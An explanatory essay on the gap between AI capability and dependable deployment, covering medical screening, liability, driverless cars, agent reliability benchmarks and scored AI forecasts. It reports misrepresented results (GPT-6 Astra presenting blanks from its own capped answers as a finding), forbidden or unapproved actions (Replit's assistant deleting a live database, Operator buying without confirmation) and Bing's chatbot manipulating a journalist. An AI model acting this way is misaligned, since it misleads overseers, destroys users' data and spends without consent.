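Google's eye-screening software was accurate from the start, but clinics still struggled to use it. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. In 2016 Google researchers reported software that detected this damage in photographs about as well as eye doctors. Such software could help Thailand, which had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retina specialists. Without it, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for review, and results could take ten weeks.

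For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues watched nurses use the software at 11 clinics. It rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics could not darken the room where they took the photographs, and some nurses were frustrated when the software rejected images they could read themselves. The software also needed an internet connection, and when one clinic's connection failed for two hours, staff screened 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

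Getting results quickly also created work. Under the old system, patients went home and heard later whether they needed to see a specialist. With the software, they could learn within minutes that they had to travel to a hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because the trip might be an unnecessary burden. Even a model that graded clear photographs perfectly would not have fixed the dark rooms, the failed connection or the long journeys. Better lighting, a version that worked offline and an easier referral would have helped more.

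Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. Google's software detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who reviewed the same images. Google had published its first results six years earlier, and the software's accuracy had been good throughout.

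### Who pays, and who answers for mistakes

A clinic also has to know who will pay for the software and who is liable if it is wrong. One example is IDx-DR, an American product that also diagnoses diabetic eye damage. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that US regulators allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. In its trial it detected 87% of patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

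The company accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. Otherwise, family doctors would have been responsible for eye diagnoses they were not qualified to check. Usually a specialist confirms each result and takes responsibility for it, but that uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Mousa reports that some American malpractice policies cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed. A hospital with such a policy could not let the software work unsupervised, even if the software made fewer mistakes than the hospital's staff.

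American clinics bill insurers with standard codes, and the code for eye screening by software alone did not come into use until 2021, almost three years after IDx-DR was approved. Until then, a clinic that bought the camera and software had no routine way to recover the cost. The delay would have been much the same if IDx-DR had detected 97% of cases instead of 87%.

Accuracy can still shorten these delays indirectly. Insurers will charge less to cover software that rarely errs, and health services are more likely to pay for it. But both want evidence from ordinary clinics, which takes time to collect. They then need months or years to change their rules. Much of this work cannot start until the software is good enough to test, so it comes after the technical work.

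### Do people remember only the late cases?

One objection is that these cases are famous because they ran late, while AI systems that arrive on time and work get less coverage. Google put neural machine translation into its Chinese-to-English service in September 2016, the same month it published the method. DeepMind's AlphaFold impressed biologists by predicting the shapes of proteins in November 2020, and by the following July anyone could download the program and some 350,000 predicted structures. Someone who looked only at these two cases would conclude that going from demonstration to dependable use takes months at most.

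The objection is right that we cannot judge how often AI products run late from two fields chosen for their delays, and driving may not be typical. But translation and protein prediction differ from driving in ways that fit the causes above. A reader can recognise many bad translations and ask again, and a biologist can check a predicted shape in the laboratory before relying on it. Neither product needed a regulator's permission or could directly injure someone, as a car can.

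People can also overlook delays because Waymo's success made it famous, while few remember the companies that gave up their California test permits. A survey of finished services leaves those companies out, just as records of completed software projects leave out the cancelled ones. Such a survey would also count the Epic alert as on time, because hospitals installed it before anyone had shown that it worked for them.

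Not every forecast about driving was too early. Fortune reported in 2015 that most car executives expected a commercial driverless car to take a decade or more. That was too cautious for taxis, which Waymo opened to the public five years later, but not for cars that people can buy. Dean Pomerleau, one of the two researchers on the 1995 drive, guessed in 2015 that commercial vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" away, which was right for taxis. He recalled forecasting 10 to 20 years in 1995, which was too early by at least five years. Google and Tesla, which had products to promote, gave earlier dates than Pomerleau or most of the car industry.

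A fairer test would start with a list of companies made before anyone knew the results. Researchers could take every company that held a California test permit when the number peaked at 58, find the launch date each had announced, and count how many met it, missed it or never launched. The number of permits has since fallen by 22, so at least 22 of those companies no longer hold one.

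## Do today's AI agents show the same gap?

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using websites, files and software, can now finish some jobs that would take a skilled person more than a working day, but the jobs they finish dependably are far shorter. Even so, agents have spread much faster than driverless taxis did, mostly in work where a person checks the result before it takes effect.

### The Princeton study

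Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

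| Part of reliability | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of every task under identical conditions | Low in every model, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Random tool failures with a 20% probability, changed data formats, and five rewordings of each instruction | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewordings |
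| Predictability | The agent rated its own confidence after each task | Confidence levels became more accurate, but on GAIA they were no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | A language model searched the transcripts for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

With five runs per task, an agent's consistency on a task, (2p − 1)², is 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Suppose a travel assistant attempts three bookings five times each, and succeeds five times on the first, four on the second and three on the third. It has succeeded in 12 of 15 runs, or 80%, but its consistency, the average of the three scores, is 0.47.

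The researchers averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into a single reliability score. They left out safety because averaging would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

The mixed result for predictability matters to any company deciding which work to check. Newer models are better calibrated: when they claim to be 80% sure, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that is 70% sure of everything, and succeeds 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't be used to tell which results are wrong. Companies need agents to be less confident on tasks they are going to fail. On GAIA, the models did not become noticeably better at this, and some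 of the newest were worse.

The study has several limits. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26. Each task is therefore worth almost four percentage points, and an agent that scores 80% on 26 tasks could easily score 65% or 95% on another 26 of the same kind. The team also connected each model to its tools in only one way per benchmark, and a better set-up might produce more reliable agents. Where possible, the team switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

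If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly expects to succeed will look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, predictability improved markedly, but consistency did not reliably improve, so wrong answer keys don't account for the low consistency.

A more serious problem is that an agent gets a perfect consistency score on a task it fails every time. Suppose an old agent always completes four tasks out of ten and always fails the other six. Its accuracy is 40% and its consistency is 1. A new agent always completes six of the ten and completes the other four half the time. The new agent is better, with an accuracy of 80%, but its consistency is only 0.6. Some of the inconsistency in recent models may therefore come from tasks that older models could not complete at all. This could also help explain why small models often scored as well as large ones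 on consistency, or better.

The share of tasks that an agent completes in all five runs avoids this problem. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will complete about 33% of them in all five runs and almost all of them at least once. If it instead always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both figures are 80%. Rabanser and colleagues report that the agents they tested often failed to repeat a success, so low consistency reflects a real weakness as well as the way the score is calculated.

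### Does enough capability bring reliability with it?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention, even though a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent. They regard that objection as irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect and researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

Their own formula supports the objection more strongly than that. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.16 at 70% accuracy, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent's consistency therefore has to be high well before its accuracy reaches 100%.

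Raising an agent's success rate does much less for the other parts of reliability than it does for consistency. An agent could complete 99% of airline requests in the wording its developers tested, but fail many of the same requests when customers phrase them differently. The remaining 1% of failures could be as minor as misspelt names or as serious as refunds to the wrong person. A company that wants to run an agent unattended can expect better models to solve the consistency problem, but it still has to test the agent on its own customers' requests and limit what the agent can damage.

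### How long a task can agents finish four times out of five?

METR's time horizons measure the gap in hours of human work. The table compares METR's 80% horizons for three models with the 80% horizons that their 50% horizons would predict under a constant failure rate (k = 1) and a falling one (k = 0.6). tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon if the failure rate falls | METR's 80% horizon |
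|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 36 seconds | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 2 h 12 min | 1 h 3 min |

The constant-failure-rate model overestimates the 80% horizons of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 by factors of 1.8 to 4.4. A model with a falling failure rate fits GPT-4 and GPT-5 well, but its 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is twice as long as METR's. On these figures, Opus 4.6 could do much longer tasks than GPT-5 but was less reliable relative to its capability. Its 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon, compared with roughly a sixth for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

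That apparent widening may be a measurement error. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said the true figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark has few very long tasks and the best agents complete most of it. If the 50% horizon were really 5.3 hours, an 80% horizon of about an hour would be normal. METR's estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was also very uncertain, at 4.9 hours with a range of 2.7 to 10.4 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*).

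In May, METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore probably the better measure for the newest agents, because METR has many more tasks that take an hour than tasks that take two days.

METR's November update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train models intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is harder for work such as choosing a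 research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

### Agents at work in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, has been trying to automate its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye marked the results against the standard they expect of employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

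The missing 35% made the work unusable without repair. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' answers at too short a length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who had done this would have had to rerun the experiment, however good the rest of the report was.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no better than its predecessor in October, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer who compared only benchmark scores would have missed the 17-point difference.

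Epoch's test also makes progress easy to overlook. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes each task once an agent can do it, agents will always fail the tasks that remain. The number of tasks Epoch hands over to agents, which was one in October, would be a better measure of progress.

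OpenAI's researchers give agents far more work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Even at monitoring, the agents had not reached 90%, or one nine.

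METR's figures suggest a better result, because an agent with an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of 12 hours should complete roughly 70% of three-hour tasks, and OpenAI was using newer models than Opus 4.6. Naam found a similar shortfall at Google. The 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long as the internal ones at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer could complete them from the instructions alone and a computer can mark them, but a researcher's request may depend on last week's meeting or on an unwritten preference about how the code should look. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) similarly reports that software maintainers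 rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

### Checking as a substitute for reliability

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save time if its user can check the results cheaply. Suppose a programmer would need three hours for a task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the programmer does the task by hand whenever it fails, the programmer spends on average

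checking time + (1 − p) × 3 hours

This is less than three hours if checking takes less than 3p hours. At OpenAI's overall success rate of 46%, the agent is worth using if a check takes less than 83 minutes. Even at the 25% success rate for serving code, the limit is 45 minutes.

Programmers can often check much faster than that. They run automatic tests, which take minutes, and read the change before adding it to the product. If an error gets through anyway, they can usually restore the earlier version. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because people can review their work this way. This also explains why coding assistants spread faster than driverless cars, since a passenger can't inspect a journey before taking it and nobody can undo a crash.

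Reviewing an agent's work can cut its error rate roughly tenfold. If an agent gets 90% of its changes right, and a reviewer rejects nine in ten of the plausible-looking failures, about 99% of the accepted changes will be right. If the agent succeeds only 46% of the time, the same reviewer will let more failures through, and about one in ten accepted changes would be wrong.

This works only while people can recognise the errors. A program that crashes is easy to reject. GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding about blank answers was harder to spot because its report would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not check how the experiment had run. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who tried that model before its launch, observes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. If checks take longer as errors become subtler,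 users will save less time than the rising success rate suggests.

Agents can also produce more work than people can check. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. A researcher who runs dozens of agents at once can't read everything they produce, and must either check a sample or trust other agents to check it.

In September, OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. A system that needs this much supervision can still be very useful, so the announcement is consistent with agents failing more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when they work alone.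 It marks the launch of a supervised system, and unattended research would come later.

### When nobody checks

A company that puts an agent in direct contact with customers usually can't correct the agent's mistakes before customers see them. Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a family funeral. The chatbot replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy ruled out refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. When he took the case to a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages.

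The customer had no reason to doubt the answer, and no staff member saw it in time to correct it. A chatbot used this way pays for itself only if its error rate is low. If each conversation saves the airline £5 in staff time and each serious error costs £500 in compensation and legal work, the savings disappear once 1% of conversations contain such an error. A programmer who can quickly test an agent's work, by contrast, can find it worth using even when it fails three times out of four.

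Microsoft had to restrict its Bing chatbot, which ran unattended, soon after releasing a preview in 2023. Users found that long conversations could become hostile or bizarre. In one, the chatbot tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft kept the chatbot available but limited each conversation to a few replies, and it behaved more predictably in these short exchanges.

AI agents have failed in similar ways when they could act without review. An AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, bought something without asking the user to confirm. A tool that could only propose actions would have needed a person's approval in both cases.

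These incidents all date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how often today's agents fail. The Princeton tests covered models up to mid-2026 and found far fewer rule violations in the newest ones. But wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, and an airline would have to make such errors very rare before letting an agent handle payments alone.

### How fast is the gap closing?

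For tasks of any given length, the gap is closing within a few years. tdo gives the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model that METR measured in April 2025, as 1 hour 32 minutes, so by that month the best agents were more likely than not to complete a one-hour task. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could complete such tasks about 80% of the time. The improvement took about ten months, close to the twelve expected from a falling failure rate if horizons doubled every 131 days.

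OpenAI's figures allow a similar estimate for real research. Suppose that success on its two-to-four-hour tasks keeps improving as it did between March and October 2026. Under the half-life formula, a rise from 23% to 46% means that the agents' half-life grew 1.9 times in seven months, so it doubles about every 7.6 months. At that pace:

- Agents would complete about 85% of these tasks by March 2028, which is OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
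- They would reach 90% around August 2028.
- They would reach 99% around October 2030, four years after they reached 46%.

The dates are the same if the failure rate falls during a task, because k affects the past improvement and the improvement still needed equally. The dates would differ between kinds of work. If each kind improved at the same pace, monitoring would reach 99% in just under three years and serving code in four and a half. All the dates would come sooner if progress accelerated. If half-lives on these tasks doubled every 131 days, agents would reach 99% in early 2029.

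Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they gave agents harder work as they came to trust them, the agents improved faster than the figures suggest. If they kept the most awkward work for themselves, 46% overstates how much of their job an agent could do.

The gap is not clearly closing across all tasks, because agents keep starting to complete longer ones. While they were becoming fairly reliable at one-hour tasks, they also began to complete some day-long tasks, but not reliably. Companies can reasonably wait for agents to become dependable at a fixed job, such as making a standard chart, but they will need people to check the work for as long as they keep giving agents the hardest tasks those agents can sometimes do.

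## Have forecasts of AI progress been too early or too late?

The estimate that agents will reach 99% on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks around 2030 is a forecast that assumes progress will continue at its recent pace. Enough dated forecasts about AI have now come due to check whether they tend to be too early or too late. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and in 2025 even a group of enthusiasts predicted only about half of what AI companies would earn. But people who forecast that machines would take over a whole occupation, such as driving or radiology, have usually given dates that were too early.

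### Promises from the first decades

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 39 years after the forecast, or 3.9 times as long as they had allowed. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

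Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of amateurs, and predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. If forecasters in different decades all say "about twenty years", they probably aren't responding much to progress. The study gives a reason to distrust how people chose their dates, but it doesn't show that all the dates were too early, because many had not yet passed when it was published.

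### Test scores that rose faster than forecast

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on difficult benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. That month Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, also rose faster than expected.

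Steinhardt ran a second contest for 2023, and the forecasters' predictions were again too low. His own were much better. The best scores that year were 69.6% on MATH, slightly below his median estimate (41st percentile), and 86.4% on MMLU, slightly above it (66th percentile). These two predictions are weak evidence that someone who has just seen a large forecasting error can correct for it.

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI outcomes that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

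| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised every score, so it is fairer to count the four misses as one large mistake about the pace of progress. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 according to the experts'.

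The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. So a general doubt that technology advances does not explain their misses on AI. One likely reason for the difference is that somebody has to finance and build each capture plant, and such projects run late for the same reasons as dams and railways, whereas researchers can run every test on a new AI model in the week it is finished.

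Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended each current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still not reliably better than the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The result covers all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from bioweapons to solar power, so it is little evidence of whether a trend line would have predicted the jump on MATH.

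### A year that forecasters mostly got right

Before most of 2025's new models appeared, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what the year would bring. Most found the survey through social media or the publication's newsletter. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was much more enthusiastic than the 2022 superforecasters.

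Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column below shows the actual rise in each score divided by the forecast rise, so 1.0 means the forecast was exactly right and a higher number means progress was faster than forecast.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Actual score | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
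| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert. The middle value in the last column is 1.1, so the group as a whole was slightly too cautious about these tests.

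The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasts were too low. Some respondents judged the test by how hard it looked and did not extend its trend. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would bring more scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents overestimated progress. They knew that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range and expected them to come close to the ceiling by December. The best single model solved only 81% of the problems, although the models that Epoch AI had tested solved 87% between them.

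These forecasts may have been better than those of 2021 and 2022 because the respondents were enthusiasts, or because by 2025 everyone had seen several years of rapid progress. The survey slightly supports the second explanation. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who gave later dates, though the difference was not significant. However, even the respondents who gave later dates had mostly found the survey through an AI newsletter, and nobody asked a group of sceptics the same questions.

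### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known recent forecast that looked too early. It tells a detailed story of how AI might develop from mid-2025, in which a leading company fully automates its programming and then builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. These views are consistent, because someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, may still think the event will probably come after 2030.

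Instead of waiting for 2027, the group has measured how quickly the world is following the story. The simplest way to calculate such a pace score is this:

1. Choose something the story puts a number on, such as the value of the leading company. The story has this reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication.
2. Find when it really happened. OpenAI had that valuation in October 2025, six months after publication.
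3. Divide the time in the story by the real time. Two months divided by six is 0.33, so on this measure the world moved at a third of the predicted pace.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace its scenario had predicted. Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a year's income at the current monthly rate) reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion predicted. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown on a graph the group had shared, but that graph contained an error, and the horizon was growing at 104% of the pace the group's model had actually predicted.

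The overall score also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project got 65% by averaging within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. That is a reasonable choice, because what matters most is how capable the models become, but it makes the score partly a matter of judgement.

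A pace score can also fall because the forecasters revise their estimate of the starting point. The group's most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research. At the end of 2025, they estimated that the speed-up was about as large as their original estimate for April, when the story begins. This was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate for April, so the speed-up may still have grown in between.

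The group converts the score into dates by applying the same pace to the rest of the story. The story takes 21 months to get from April 2025 to January 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, so the events of January 2027 would happen around the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives after 33 months in the story, would take 51 months, until mid-2029. Because the group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, it moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

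In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated a faster pace, roughly 70–90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would bring full automation of programming in mid-2027. But they had dropped the old benchmark predictions and some of those about computing power, so some of the increase since February may come from scoring a different set of predictions.

Both scores also come from the less controversial part of *AI 2027*, which describes steady progress on already visible trends up to the end of 2026. The disputed claim is that AI will then speed up its own development enormously, and a forecaster can be right about the earlier progress but wrong about that.

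### Dates that moved both ways

The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table gives two members' median dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
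|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved earlier by about two years over eight months. In April the two forecasters cited faster growth in METR's time horizons, which they now expected to double every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Part of the change in his date therefore came from lowering the requirement, not from any measured increase in speed.

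The uncertainty around the medians is also wide. In August Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. All the August dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development.

A larger change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that level by November was below 4%. The group now thinks AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to dismiss all its human researchers, a more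 demanding milestone than the automated coder.

This estimate suggests that forecasters known for predicting very early dates forecast too late a date on the measure they care about most. But it is only one estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end of that range, the result would be much less surprising.

Forecasts built on a mathematical model can move this far because the answer may depend on one or two uncertain numbers. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, training would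 become 3.7 times as efficient at her rate and 243 times as efficient at the higher one. She had taken her figure mainly from research on one old image-recognition task, where programmers had already found the easy improvements. She had said she was least sure of this part of her forecast.

### A target that OpenAI says it met

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal" (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025), so this was a target, not a forecast. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". If its measurements are right, the overrun ratio was about 1.0.

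Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because the goal had no published test. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the planned intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. When OpenAI declared success, its definition required only that the intern be able to do well-defined research tasks, some of them days long, under human direction. A system that completed a few such tasks and failed at most of them would meet that definition, whether or not it accelerated research.

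According to OpenAI's own figures, by mid-August its research agents worked 3.1 days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. But people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system also decided which tasks counted as successful, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI probably met the intern goal in a useful sense, though a stricter judge might have asked for fewer interventions.

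The description of the next goal has changed too. The Decoder reported that the goal was a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it aims to build one that can work under human supervision. The reporter's paraphrase may explain part of the difference, and a system could run projects independently while people supervise it. Still, in March 2028 OpenAI might have a system that fits only one of these descriptions. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes Altman as preferring to define an automated researcher rather than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which can mean anything from a versatile assistant to a machine that outperforms everyone). Defining an automated researcher would be an improvement if OpenAI published the definition, with a pass mark, well before the deadline.

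### Are models impressive early and useful late?

Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but become more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. This could explain why some forecasts were too early and others too late. If he is right, forecasters should trust early dates for benchmark scores and late dates for economic effects.

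Revenue is the strongest evidence against him. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old figure explains roughly two-fifths of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8 times that year.

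*AI 2027* also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, although most of its other predictions were too optimistic. Sales of individual products have grown quickly as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers probably wouldn't spend that much on it if it were impressive but not useful.

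Studies of productivity fit Patel's remark better. In a randomised METR trial using AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks where they could use AI than on those where they couldn't. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times. They used newer models and may have overestimated the effect, so the true figure for most programmers was probably between METR's estimate and theirs.

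Public opinion has barely moved. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Personal assistants that could order food or book a trip also did not attract many users that year, as *AI 2027* had predicted.

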